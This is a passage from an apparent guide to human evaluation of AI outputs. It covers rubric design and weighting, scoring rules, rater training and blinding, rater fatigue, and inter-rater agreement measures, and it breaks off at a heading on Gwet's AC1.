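Reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of their high standards. The percentage depends on how strict the reviewers were, so it isn't an error rate, but it suggests that an expert's first draft is rarely ready to use.

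The person who wrote each criterion also marked outputs against it, and writers can't easily notice ambiguity in their own words. To check for ambiguity, two other specialists re-marked 1,127 output-criterion pairs. Agreement was very high (Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.912), so other people in the same field could evidently understand the criteria.

But agreement does not make a criterion right, and two published examples from the chemistry tasks have problems that the reviews missed. One task involves adding sodium hydroxide to a mixture of two acids. A criterion accepts 0.11938 litres, plus or minus 0.001, as the volume that brings the mixture to pH 7. The task separately asks for the volume that neutralises both acids, which is 0.12 litres. This is also within the tolerance, so a reply that confused the two and gave 0.12 litres for both would get credit for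 both, even though the pH at that volume is about 9.

The other criterion requires a reply to identify "the mechanism of the ylide formation as SN2 substitution". An ylide is a reagent for joining carbon atoms. In the usual method, SN2 substitution produces a phosphonium salt, and a base then removes a proton from the salt to form the ylide. A model grader failed a reply on the criterion for this reason. Wang and colleagues list this as a grader mistake, but the grader's reasoning is chemically correct.

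Experts can also revise criteria that a model has drafted. For *OfficeTown*, a benchmark of 406 office tasks from simulated organisations, a language model drafted the criteria and another model checked them for gaps and overlaps (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026). Then 71 experts proposed edits, removals, mergers and splits, and rated the importance of the criteria. This saves drafting time, but experts may correct the drafted criteria without noticing that others are missing.

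### Calculating a score

The usual formula for a weighted rubric is:

score = sum of the weights of the criteria met ÷ sum of the positive weights

Suppose the pharmacist gives the headache rubric the weights below, and a system replies, "Wait until 4 pm for more paracetamol. You could take ibuprofen now if it normally agrees with you. Check that any cold remedy you're taking doesn't contain paracetamol too." Two raters mark the reply.

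| Criterion | Weight | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 4 pm as the earliest time for the next dose | +10 | met | met |
| Gives the limit of eight tablets in 24 hours | +5 | not met | not met |
| Warns about other medicines with paracetamol | +3 | met | met |
| Suggests another painkiller without saying who should avoid it | −8 | met | not met |
| **Score** | | **5/18 = 28%** | **13/18 = 72%** |

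The positive weights add up to 18. Rater 1 gives the reply 10 + 3 − 8 = 5 points, or 28%. Rater 2 thinks that "if it normally agrees with you" is enough of a warning, so the reply keeps all 13 points, or 72%. The raters agree on three of the four criteria, but their scores are 44 percentage points apart. A criterion with a large weight needs especially careful wording because disagreement about it has a large effect on the score.

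Negative criteria also need clear instructions, because "met" means the output has the fault described. A rater who works quickly and takes "met" as praise will accidentally cause the same 44-point difference.

The pharmacist could avoid negative weights by rewording the last criterion as "does not suggest another painkiller without saying who should avoid it" and giving it a weight of +8. The positive weights would then add up to 26, and the two scores would be 13/26 (50%) and 21/26 (81%). But a blank reply would also meet this criterion and score 8/26 (31%), whereas it scores zero with the negative weight. The drawback of the negative weight is that an output can score below zero. One that met only the original last criterion would get −8/18 (−44%), and the evaluator would have to decide whether to report that or count it as zero.

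ProfBench gives each criterion a positive weight, from 1 for an additional criterion to 4 for a critical one, so an output's score is the share of the total weight that it earns.

### Equal weights, importance weights and double counting

Giving every criterion the same weight is simpler, and the expert doesn't have to defend the numbers, but it can rank the worse output first. With equal weights on the three positive criteria in the table, a reply that gives only the 4 pm rule scores 1/3 (33%), and a reply that makes only the other two points scores 2/3 (67%). With the pharmacist's weights, the first scores 10/18 (56%) and the second 8/18 (44%). The pharmacist's order is surely better, because only the first reply answers the question.

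*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker example, in which two replies answer a question about the capital of France. One correctly says Paris, while the other names the wrong city but includes a heading and a friendly closing remark. If all criteria have equal weight, the wrong reply scores higher because of its style.

Overlapping criteria have a similar effect, because an output gets credit more than once for the same property. Suppose the headache rubric also had a +3 criterion, "advises checking the packets of other medicines for paracetamol". A reply that mentioned only cold remedies could then earn 6/21 (29%) instead of 3/18 (17%). The point about other medicines would count for more because the writer stated it twice, even though nobody decided that it should.

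To set weights, Yang and colleagues use a model to compare the criteria two at a time and pick the one that matters more for the prompt. They run each comparison in both orders and treat the two criteria as equal if the results conflict. The more important criterion should have a fixed multiple of the other's weight, and a standard calculation finds the weights that best fit all the comparisons. If the multiple is 2, and the first of three criteria matters more than the other two, which are equal, the weights are 50%, 25% and 25%. People could make these comparisons too, but a rubric with 30 criteria has 435 pairs, which helps explain why benchmark builders usually ask experts to assign each criterion a level of importance instead.

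The measured benefit of weighting is small. Yang and colleagues measured accuracy as how often the higher-scoring reply in a pair was the one people preferred. On RubricBench, accuracy rose from 77.1% with equal weights to 79.5% with their weights, and across six benchmarks the gains ranged from 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. They chose two of the method's settings separately for each benchmark, which may inflate the gains. On one benchmark of research questions, another method that reduces the weight of correlated criteria did almost as well (61.0% against 61.2%), so avoiding double counting may account for much of the gain there. Models set the weights and judged the criteria in all these tests, and an expert's weights might do better or worse.

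The gains from weighting a long rubric are also likely to be small because each criterion makes up little of the total score. An average ProfBench task has about 31 criteria, and their weights add up to about 90. Missing a critical criterion, which has a weight of 4, lowers the score by 4.4 percentage points, compared with 3.3 under equal weights. With 30 other criteria, a four-level scale barely distinguishes an essential requirement from a routine one, so a writer who thinks that one failure should make the whole output fail has to use a much larger weight or a separate rule.

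### Partial credit or every criterion

One such rule counts an output as successful only if it meets every criterion. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, had a model turn instructors' solutions to 615 questions from business-school cases into checklists with equal weights, averaging about 14 criteria each. A model grader then marked the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 88.4% of the criteria on average, but met all of them on only 49.6% of the questions.

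If its failures had occurred at random, it would have completed only about 19% of the questions (0.884 multiplied by itself about 14 times). The failures are therefore concentrated in some questions, and many of the other answers are complete.

The choice of scoring rule can also change which system ranks higher. In *OfficeTown*, GPT-5.6 Terra has a higher weighted score than Claude Opus 5.5, 76.1 against 67.5, but Claude meets all the required criteria on 50.7% of tasks and Terra on 39.4%. A manager might choose Terra for drafts to revise and Claude for finished documents.

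Patel and colleagues warn that the strict rule may be unreasonable for subjective questions, since an instructor would give many incomplete answers a good mark. Mistakes in the rubric also affect the strict rule more than they affect the average score. If 2% of the criteria were faulty, so that no good answer could meet them, about 24% of questions with 14 criteria would be impossible to complete, but the average score would fall by only about 2 points. In the business benchmark, 6.2% of the criteria were never met by any of the three main models. Some of these may be hard and others faulty.

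A compromise is to apply the strict rule only to critical criteria, but even this is demanding. GPT-6 Astra, the leading model on *OfficeTown*, earns 88.8% of the weight of the critical criteria on average but misses at least one of them on 20.8% of the tasks that have critical criteria.

### When different people write the rubric

Two competent experts will rarely write the same rubric for a task, and asking one to approve the other's rubric won't reveal how their own would differ. As a better check, Patel and colleagues had three trained annotators each write a rubric for some of the questions and mark the answers with it before seeing the model's rubric or scores. Comparing the results tests the choice of criteria as well as the marking.

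The number of criteria in a rubric affects the score. Suppose one writer divides a good answer into eight equally weighted criteria and another divides it into twelve. An answer that misses one criterion loses 12.5 points out of 100 on the first rubric and 8.3 on the second. Scores are therefore hard to compare across tasks when different writers wrote the rubrics, though two systems marked with the same rubric are scored on the same scale.

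For RubricBench, two expert annotators independently wrote a rubric for each instruction. A senior reviewer then combined the two, kept only criteria that reflected a consensus, and dropped any that were subjective, ambiguous or inessential. The finished rubrics have between two and ten yes-or-no criteria, usually four to six. This procedure removes personal preferences, but it may remove a good point that only one annotator noticed.

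### How much a good rubric helps people

Zhang and colleagues also tested how people judge when they have to use a poor rubric. Their benchmark has 1,147 pairs of replies, each labelled with the reply that people prefer. They selected pairs that are hard to judge, for example because the worse reply is much longer, better formatted or more confident. Two experienced annotators and Google's Gemini judged 100 of these pairs with human-written rubrics and with rubrics written by Gemini.

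| Who judged | Human-written rubrics | Gemini-written rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

Guessing would give 50%, so people using the Gemini-written rubrics did only slightly better than chance. The 31-point difference is far too large to be random variation in a small sample. But the annotators never judged the pairs without a rubric, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from good rubrics helping them and how much from bad rubrics misleading them. The experiment also used pairs chosen to mislead a judge, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs.

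One case shows how a rubric can reverse a judgement. A user wrote "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric required the reply to notice the missing rate and ask for it, rather than calculate with a guess. The model-written rubric checked whether the arithmetic was right for whatever rate the reply assumed, so it favoured a reply that assumed 3% over one that asked for the rate. The human-written rubric at least addressed the missing rate, but it is open to argument too, because some users would like a worked example with a clearly stated assumption.

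Such gaps were common. Five methods of generating rubrics with models recovered between 26% and 54% of the human-written criteria, and between 54% and 76% of the model-written criteria matched nothing that people had written. Zhang and colleagues call these unmatched criteria hallucinations, which is too harsh, since the label would include sensible criteria that the annotators had not thought of. Generating more rubrics did not improve accuracy, which for GPT-4o-mini was 48.0% with four generated rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Adding human-written criteria did improve it, from 75.4% with two criteria to 85.3% with eight for Gemini 3 Flash. The models that have since replaced those tested may write better rubrics.

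### What a rubric leaves out

Even accurate criteria cover only what their writer thought of. Sharma, Kenstler and Liu, in *RubricRobustness*, tested this by deliberately damaging replies and rescoring them on HealthBench and WildBench, another benchmark with rubrics. Scores fell sharply when they reversed the meaning of sentences, but much less when they added irrelevant ones. With irrelevant sentences, they often had to change more than 35% of the sentences to lower a score by 25%.

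The difference makes sense if most criteria are facts that a reply must contain. Reversing a sentence removes a required fact, but adding a sentence leaves all the required facts in place. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their checklists also miss false or unsupported statements outside the listed points. A reply to the headache question could give the right time, limit and warning, then add that paracetamol is safe with any amount of alcohol, and still get full marks. Models graded the replies in these tests, so part of the result may come from the graders and not the rubrics.

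Writers can add negative criteria for the most likely errors, but they can't list every possible one. A general criterion, such as "contains a false statement that could cause harm", covers more errors, but the rater then needs enough knowledge to recognise the false statement. A detailed rubric was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

### Removing the criteria, then the official answer

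Writing detailed criteria takes a lot of expert time, so it matters whether graders could use a good reference answer instead. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, compared the two directly, with models grading answers to questions from Taiwanese national examinations. For most questions, the examiners had published an official answer and criteria for how many marks each level of performance earns.

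Two models, each run at three levels of reasoning effort, served as six graders. They marked answers that the same two models had written to 12 questions, once with the full guidance, once with the official answer but no criteria, and once with neither. Lin measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than from the graders. A value of 1 would mean that the choice of grader made no difference.

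Reliability was 0.880 with the full guidance and 0.888 with the official answer alone, so removing the criteria made no measurable difference. Removing the official answer as well lowered reliability to 0.628. The graders also gave higher scores, by 7.4% of full marks, and separated good answers from weak ones less clearly. A mathematics question and one civics question were exceptions, apparently because the graders could work out the answer without it being provided. On questions where they needed the official answer, the gap between the scores of the best and worst answers shrank to about a third.

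Lin concludes that the official answer provides nearly all the benefit of grading guidance and that detailed criteria are redundant once a grader has it. This conclusion rests on only nine of the 12 questions, worth between 3 and 8 marks, most of them short answers in geography, civics and chemistry. The other three were essays with no official answer, so removing the criteria left graders with no guidance. Graders gave all the essays on a question nearly the same mark whatever guidance they had, so these questions could hardly show an effect either way.

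All the graders were models. The experiment shows that these models can mark consistently from an official answer, but it doesn't show that people can, or that an examiner would give the same marks. The six graders were based on two models, so they probably read an official answer in much the same way. Human raters have different training and habits, and may disagree about how many marks a half-right answer deserves. Published levels are meant to settle that question, so removing them might reduce agreement among people more than among models. Testing this would require giving human raters the same three kinds of guidance and comparing their marks.

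The RubricBench experiment did involve people, but it compared good criteria with bad ones, not criteria with an official answer. Its results are compatible with Lin's. In both studies, graders did well when they had specific information about what was right for that task, whether as an official answer or a list of requirements.

A single official answer can give a rater that information only if good replies resemble one another. A rater could probably learn most of what is in the rubric from the pharmacist's answer to the headache question. For the question about dinner in New York with a vegan friend, an official answer naming one restaurant would be of little help in judging a reply that named another. The rater would need the list of requirements that any suitable restaurant must meet.

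## Having people score the outputs

Once the rubric or reference answer is ready, the evaluator has to find people who can apply it. The evaluator also has to arrange the work so that ratings depend on the outputs and not on the system's name, the order of the outputs on the screen or how tired the rater is.

### Choosing and training raters

Credentials are the usual first filter for raters, but a good pharmacist may still be bad at following a rubric. For *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, ByteDance therefore tests its experts in two stages. Candidates take an exam in their field, then do a trial task under the same instructions as the real work. A senior specialist reviews the trial and can return or reject it. ByteDance used this procedure mainly to select people who write tasks and criteria, but it suits raters equally well.

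A trial for raters is easier to mark if the answers are already known. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 16 people with at least a master's degree to choose between pairs of long research reports written by AI systems. Each person first practised on 20 pairs for which the researchers had agreed on the better report. To qualify, a rater had to match at least 16 of the researchers' choices and then discuss the choices with the lead rater.

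A test of this length keeps out almost everyone who guesses, since only 0.6% of them would pass. It is much worse at separating good raters from mediocre ones. A rater who would match the researchers on 70% of pairs in the long run has a 24% chance of passing, and one who would match them on 85% has a 17% chance of failing. The test also favors people who share the researchers' taste, which can raise agreement without making the ratings more valid.

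Training reviewers can take up a large part of the budget. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), a study that included chatbots' replies to counselling prompts, calibrating the experts and training the reviewers took 55 of the 218 hours of human work and $4,000 of the $10,528 spent on that work.

### Blind, random and independent

Raters who know which company made an output may score it higher or lower because of the company. Lv and colleagues removed system names from the reports and randomly labelled them Report 1 and Report 2. If raters pick the report on the left 55% of the time when two reports are equally good, a system that always appears on the left would win 55% of these pairs. With random placement, it would win 50%. Randomising the order separately for each rater is best, because three raters who all see a pair in the same order share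 the same bias, and a majority vote won't remove it.

Lv and colleagues also told raters to note what the question asked for, read each report in full without comparing the two, and only then go back and compare them. This guards against choosing a winner from the opening paragraphs.

Raters should not see one another's ratings, or a model's, before giving their own. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 410 crowd workers made more than 7,000 judgements on subjective labelling tasks. Workers who saw a model's suggestions were no faster than the others, but they were more confident, and their labels moved towards the model's. When the researchers used these labels to test a model, its score on some labels rose by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. An evaluator who asks people to approve a model's ratings may therefore be testing the model against its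 own ratings.

Many evaluators also require a short reason for each rating. Lv and colleagues asked for one to three sentences on the main factor behind each choice and used them only for auditing. Unlike a bare preference, a reason such as "Report 1 contradicts itself on the timeline" gives an auditor a claim to check. But writing reasons takes time, and a rater may choose on instinct and then make up a respectable reason.

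### Fatigue and drift

Ratings of the same outputs can change during a long project. For *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language. The software recorded the exact time of every label, which makes the study useful for tracking how raters change, although the tweets were not AI outputs.

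Chance-corrected agreement (kappa) fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 tweets to 0.60 in the seventh. The kappa for the whole project, 0.76, does not show this decline.

Abdulmumin and colleagues found little sign that working faster caused the fall in agreement. The students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable, and agreement fell most sharply after their pace had levelled off. Two of the three gave the same label several times in a row more often in later batches, which could mean they had stopped thinking about each tweet. But the average run of identical labels grew only from about 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9. If the labels had come in random order, in the proportions found in the finished dataset, the average run would have been about 1.6.

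The strongest pattern was that the students agreed more when they labelled a tweet at nearly the same time. Kappa was 0.98 for the 901 tweets that all three labelled within the same minute, and 0.65 for tweets they labelled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues link the wider gaps to coursework and tests, which spread the later batches over more days. Another possible explanation for the high agreement is that the students talked as they worked. The software hid their labels from one another, but at roughly 9 to 20 seconds per tweet, they could label the same tweet within a minute 901 times only if they started together and kept pace. If they did talk, the high early agreement is misleading, and the later agreement is closer to what independent raters achieve. Either way, evaluators should calculate agreement separately for each batch.

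Limiting raters' working time is an easy precaution. Lv and colleagues let raters judge at most 30 pairs a day and work at most four hours without a break. They expected each pair to take 10 to 15 minutes, and sent back any judgement made in under three minutes for another rating.

Speed alone is weak evidence of carelessness. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), raters compared pairs of 500-word stories on six qualities, and one rater was much faster than the rest. The researchers kept this rater's judgements because the rater was a professional reader who worked at a steady pace, and because removing the judgements would have changed the overall win rates by only 0.2 to 1.9 points. The last reason is the weakest, because one rater among several can answer at random without moving the average much.

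Known-answer checks test attention more directly, but only if there are enough of them. Lv and colleagues made 5% of each batch known-answer pairs and paused any rater whose accuracy on them fell below 80% over a moving window of 50 items. Each of the 5,651 pairs received three ratings, and the average rater judged about 1,060 pairs. If the window counts only known-answer pairs, a rater must judge about 1,000 pairs to fill it, which is nearly their whole workload. If it counts all pairs, it contains only two or three checks. The checks also came from the practice set, so raters had already seen them and might remember the answers.

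### Raters who let a chatbot do the work

A rater can now paste the task into a chatbot and copy its answer. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 researchers had noticed AI-written text in those answers. Among researchers with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed it, which suggests that others had missed it. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted to using generative AI to fill in the survey itself.

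The most common warning signs, each named by 28 of the 44, were writing that sounded like AI and unusually fast completion. Only the second is useful when a rater just ticks "met" or "not met", because there is no writing to check. This is another reason to ask for a written explanation, though raters could use a chatbot to write that too.

About 31 of the 44 researchers had taken precautions but still found AI-written text. Most of them had warned workers against using AI or included attention checks, and about a third had disabled copying and pasting. The survey can't show how much these measures helped, because researchers whose precautions fully worked would have had no AI-written text to report.

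Checking raters against one another may make the problem of chatbot use worse. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that 165 American crowd workers, who labeled texts with pasting disabled and checks for bots, agreed with other human coders less than language models did. An evaluator who drops the raters with the lowest agreement could therefore drop honest workers and keep those who copy from a chatbot. Two raters who use the same chatbot will also agree with each other, which will look like reliability. Supervised sessions are safer, but they cost more and rule out most anonymous workers.

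### Four ways to record a judgement

The form that raters fill in determines what the evaluator can learn from them.

| Format | What it records | Main cost | What often goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met or not met | Whether the output satisfies each criterion | One judgement for every criterion | Borderline cases; faults outside the rubric |
| Graded scale | How good the output is on each quality | Training raters to use the scale alike | Bunching at one end; halo effects |
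| Preference | Which of two outputs is better overall | Reading both outputs | Forced choices between equals; size of the gap is lost |
| Error spans | Where each error is and how serious it is | Trained raters and slow reading | Raters mark different errors |

A rater can quickly decide whether an output meets a narrow criterion, but a rubric can contain many such criteria. In Huang, Yan and colleagues' *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for AI research reports, each criterion tests whether a report covers one relationship drawn from Wikipedia. Raters checked 3,695 criteria for 12 reports, or about 308 per report. At one minute each, that would take one rater about five hours per report.

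The format also forces raters to decide borderline cases, such as whether "a couple more hours" means 4 pm. The *DRBench Pro* raters had a third option, "partially satisfied", for reports that covered a substantive part of a requirement but missed an essential detail. This spares them some hard choices, but they also have to decide where "partially satisfied" ends and "satisfied" begins. The researchers counted "partially satisfied" ratings as not satisfied when calculating scores.

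**Graded scales.** A score from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10 can show how well a reply explains something, which a mark of "met" cannot. Scales work badly when nearly every output gets the same score. In SummEval, a collection of summaries rated by people from 1 to 5, 88% of the fluency ratings and 89% of the consistency ratings were 5s, according to *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). These ratings can identify a bad summary but can't separate a good one from an excellent one. The coherence ratings were much more spread out, with only 25% at 5, so the problem was using this scale for qualities that most of the summaries already had.

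Raters also differ in strictness, so one person's 7 may be another's 5. When Huang, Yan and colleagues collected ratings of whole reports, they had the same three people rate all six reports for each research question, so a strict rater lowered all six scores and had little effect on the ranking. If a different person had rated each report, a system could have ranked lower because its rater was strict.

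A *halo effect* occurs when a rater's opinion of one quality influences the rating of another. A clear, friendly reply to the headache question might get a high mark for accuracy even though it gives the wrong time. The risk is greatest when a rater fills in several scales for the same output at the same time, as the *DRBench Pro* raters did for breadth, depth and overall quality. The scores may then look independent when they mostly reflect a single opinion. Evaluators can reduce the effect by having raters score every output for accuracy before anyone scores clarity, but this means reading each output more than once.

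Evaluators sometimes merge neighbouring points on a scale when they measure agreement. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* treats empathy scores of 1 and 2 as the same because both mean that empathy is present. Merging them is reasonable if the only question is whether a reply shows empathy, but the resulting agreement figure doesn't support conclusions about how much empathy it shows.

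**Preferences.** Raters often find it easier to say which of two reports is better than to score either one, and they don't have to share a scale. But they have to read both reports. At 10 to 15 minutes a pair, the ratings that Lv and colleagues collected would have taken about 2,800 to 4,200 hours.

The researchers did not allow ties. In a pilot, raters had used the tie option mostly for close pairs, which then became the noisiest part of the data. Forcing a choice makes the winner arbitrary when two reports are equally good. Raters could record their confidence as low, medium or high, and the researchers re-examined low-confidence pairs. If an evaluator does allow ties, the instructions should define how close two outputs have to be, or cautious raters will use the option far more than decisive ones.

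**Error spans.** Translation evaluators often ask raters to highlight each mistake. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compares two such schemes. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the rater marks the words that are wrong, names the type of error and says whether it is major or minor. A formula adds up the penalties, usually 5 for a major error, 1 for a minor error and 0.1 for punctuation. A translation with one major error, two minor ones and a misplaced comma gets 7.1 penalty points. In the simpler Error Span Annotation (ESA), the rater marks the errors and their severity but gives the overall score directly.

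With either scheme, developers can see exactly what to fix, but raters often mark different things. Almaghout and colleagues measured the overlap between two raters with F1, which here is twice the number of matching marks divided by the total number of both raters' marks. If one rater marks four errors, another marks six, and three of them match, F1 is 6/10, or 0.6. On an MQM test set of English–German and Chinese–English translations, F1 between human raters was only 0.51, even though two marks counted as a match if they shared a single character. It was 0.45 when both marks had to be major errors and 0.33 when both had to be minor. Raters also rarely agreed on which passages had no errors, with an F1 of 0.10.

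This problem gets more serious as systems improve, because good translations differ mainly in their minor errors. It would also arise with other kinds of output. Two raters might both highlight "a couple more hours" in the headache reply, but if one called it a minor ambiguity and the other a major safety error, their penalties would differ by a factor of five.

Two methods look promising for making error marking more reliable or cheaper. Song and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Almaghout and colleagues, found that raters agreed more when they marked two translations side by side than when they marked each separately. Zouhar and colleagues (2025) gave ESA raters AI assistance. The raters marked 1.6 errors per passage instead of 0.5, and skipping passages that the AI marked as error-free cut the budget by 24%. Some of the extra marks are probably errors that people would have missed, but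 others may be false alarms, because raters tend to accept a model's suggestions.

### How experts grade GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used preferences to compare AI systems with professionals. The OpenAI benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a legal document or a sales forecast. The project's experts needed at least four years' experience in their occupation and had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz after training. They graded a publicly released subset of 220 tasks.

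For each comparison, an expert in the relevant occupation received the request, any reference files, and two or more unlabelled pieces of work to rank. The researchers compared each AI output with a human professional's work, and a grader could prefer either or call a tie. Graders also had to justify their choices in detail, which let the researchers work out why outputs lost, for instance because they didn't follow an instruction or had formatting errors.

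The researchers ran each model three times on every task, and three experts graded each output. This gives nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 per model across the 220 tasks. Repeating the runs shows how much a model's work varies between attempts, and using several graders shows how much they disagree about the same output.

Each comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model takes about 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work. Experts took an average of 109 minutes the first time they graded a task, which Patwardhan and colleagues value at $86 using median wages. If every comparison took that long, grading one model would take about 3,600 hours and cost about $170,000. The real time is probably lower because graders who return to a task already know the files, but experts this senior would charge more than the median wage.

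Two experts who graded the same output agreed 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues counted a tie against a win or a loss as half an agreement, so the raw agreement rate would be lower unless no grader ever chose a tie. For example, if three graders record a win, a tie and a loss, their three pairs score 0.5, 0.5 and 0, for an average of 33%. Graders who flipped a coin between win and loss would agree 50% of the time.

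The researchers later took outputs from one model that had lost to the human professional's work and asked other experts how bad they were. In about 23% of these ratings, the expert thought the model's work was better. About 29% called the work bad or catastrophic, and the most common verdict was that it was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. A plain preference counts all of these as the same loss, but a manager deciding whether to use the system would need to distinguish between them.

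The blinding was also imperfect. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from files but left the style and content alone. They warn that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, that Claude often wrote in the first person, and that Grok sometimes called itself Grok. Even a grader who doesn't recognise the model could tell which work came from a machine, then mark it down because they dislike AI or mark it up because they expect AI to be thorough. Asking graders afterwards which piece they think a person made is better than rewriting the outputs to hide their style, which would change the work being evaluated. If graders are usually right, the comparison wasn't really blind, and the evaluator can test whether those who guessed correctly gave different ratings.

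### Agreement on preferences and on criteria

People seem to agree far more about narrow criteria than about which output is better.

| Study | What raters judged | Raw agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Which of two research reports is better | 71.4% | Fleiss' kappa 0.43 |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Whether AI or human work is better, with ties | 71%, with half credit for ties | – |
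| Huang, Yan and colleagues | Whether a report satisfies a criterion, fully, partly or not at all | – | Cohen's kappa 0.84 |

The highest agreement comes from *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of professional tasks that involve drawings, charts, scans and maps. Three experts independently marked one output for each of 50 tasks, giving a pass or fail and a written reason for every criterion. Their raw agreement was 99.8%, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.996.

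This contrast is unsurprising. Two raters who prefer different research reports may agree about the qualities of each report but disagree about whether depth matters more than clarity. The person who writes a rubric makes that choice for the raters. The MKA criteria also state the expected value and the tolerance, so a rater often only has to find a number in a spreadsheet and compare it with that value.

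But these studies don't prove that narrow criteria cause higher agreement, because much else differs between them. Lv and colleagues deliberately made the choices hard by discarding weak reports and keeping the two best for each question. Singh and colleagues used only criteria with high weights and left out some that the outputs passed easily. The raters had different training, and the studies used different measures of agreement. Subject matter also affects agreement. Among the preferences for research reports, kappa was 0.50 for law and 0.35 for the arts, though the format and the pool of raters were the same.

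The MKA figure is also surprisingly high for human work. If occasional slips were the only source of disagreement, each expert would have made about one slip per 1,000 judgements. That may be possible with such precise criteria, but three people who relied on the same tool could produce the same agreement figure as three careful experts.

To compare pairwise choice and rubric scoring fairly, an evaluator would randomly assign raters from one pool to two groups and give both groups the same pairs of outputs. One group would choose the better output in each pair, and the other would score both outputs against a rubric. The evaluator could then compare how often raters within each group favoured the same output. Raters using the rubric might agree on nearly every criterion but still favour different outputs if the total scores were so close that one disputed criterion decided which was higher.

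## Calculating how far raters agree

The agreement figures so far come from several measures, and the same ratings can produce 0.85 on one and 0.31 on another. To see why, suppose two raters judge the same 100 replies to the headache question on one criterion, whether the reply states the limit of eight tablets in 24 hours.

| | Rater 2: met | Rater 2: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: met | 80 | 8 | 88 |
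| Rater 1: not met | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

The raters gave the same rating to 80 + 5 = 85 of the 100 outputs, so raw agreement is 0.85. Raw agreement works for any number of raters and any set of categories, but it does not correct for agreement by chance. Someone who marked every output "met" without reading it would match Rater 1 on 88 outputs, three more than Rater 2 did.

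The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960:

κ = (Po − Pe) ÷ (1 − Pe)

Po is raw agreement and Pe is the agreement that chance alone would produce. The denominator is the largest possible improvement on chance, so kappa is the share of that improvement that the raters achieved. It is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when agreement is the same as chance, and negative when agreement is worse than chance.

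For Cohen, chance means that both raters hand out ratings without looking at the outputs, while each keeps to their own usual share of "met". Rater 1's share is 88% and Rater 2's is 87%, so:

Pe = 0.88 × 0.87 + 0.12 × 0.13 = 0.78

κ = (0.85 − 0.78) ÷ (1 − 0.78) = 0.31 (using unrounded figures)

Cohen's kappa is for two raters who have both rated every output, using categories with no order. If one of them skipped an output, that output is left out of the calculation.

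### More raters and missing ratings

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters. Different people can rate different outputs, but every output needs the same number of ratings. Po is the share of rating pairs within an output that match, averaged over the outputs. Pe is the agreement expected if every rating were drawn at random from one common pool. Of the 200 ratings in the table above, 175 are "met", so Pe = 0.875² + 0.125² = 0.78, and kappa is again 0.31.

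The small paracetamol table near the start had three raters and six rows. Of the 18 pairs of ratings, 14 matched (0.78), and 10 of the 18 individual ratings were "met". Pe is therefore (10/18)² + (8/18)² = 0.51, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.55.

With two raters, Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa differ noticeably only if one rater is stricter. Suppose that, of 100 outputs, Rater 1 marks 90 "met" and Rater 2 marks 60, with 58 in common. Raw agreement is 0.66. Cohen's kappa is 0.19 because it uses each rater's own share of "met" marks, and raters with such different shares would agree less often by chance. Fleiss' kappa is 0.09 because it pools the shares and so treats the difference in strictness as disagreement. If an evaluator regards the raters as interchangeable, Fleiss' kappa is fairer. In most studies the gap is tiny. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports both kappas for the same two annotators,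 0.737 and 0.734.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Do ÷ De

Do is the observed disagreement, here 0.15. De is how often two ratings would differ if someone drew them at random from the whole pool, without putting the first one back:

De = 2 × 175 × 25 ÷ (200 × 199) = 0.22

That makes alpha 0.32. Alpha pools the ratings, so it is closely related to Fleiss' kappa, but with a correction for small samples, which raises the value for the six-row table from 0.55 to 0.575. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing agreement measures, equates alpha with Cohen's kappa when there are two raters and no missing ratings, but Cohen's kappa doesn't pool the ratings.

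Alpha's main advantage is that it can use any output with at least two ratings. Suppose Rater 3 had not judged whether output B tells the person to wait until 4 pm. Alpha for the six-row table would fall from 0.575 to 0.56. The evaluator would have to delete the whole row to calculate Fleiss' kappa, which would rise from 0.55 to 0.73 because that row was one of only two on which the raters disagreed. Alpha therefore suits a table as sparse as the HealthBench physicians' ratings. It also has versions for ordered categories and for numbers, which treat large differences as worse disagreements than small ones.

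### Gwet's AC1

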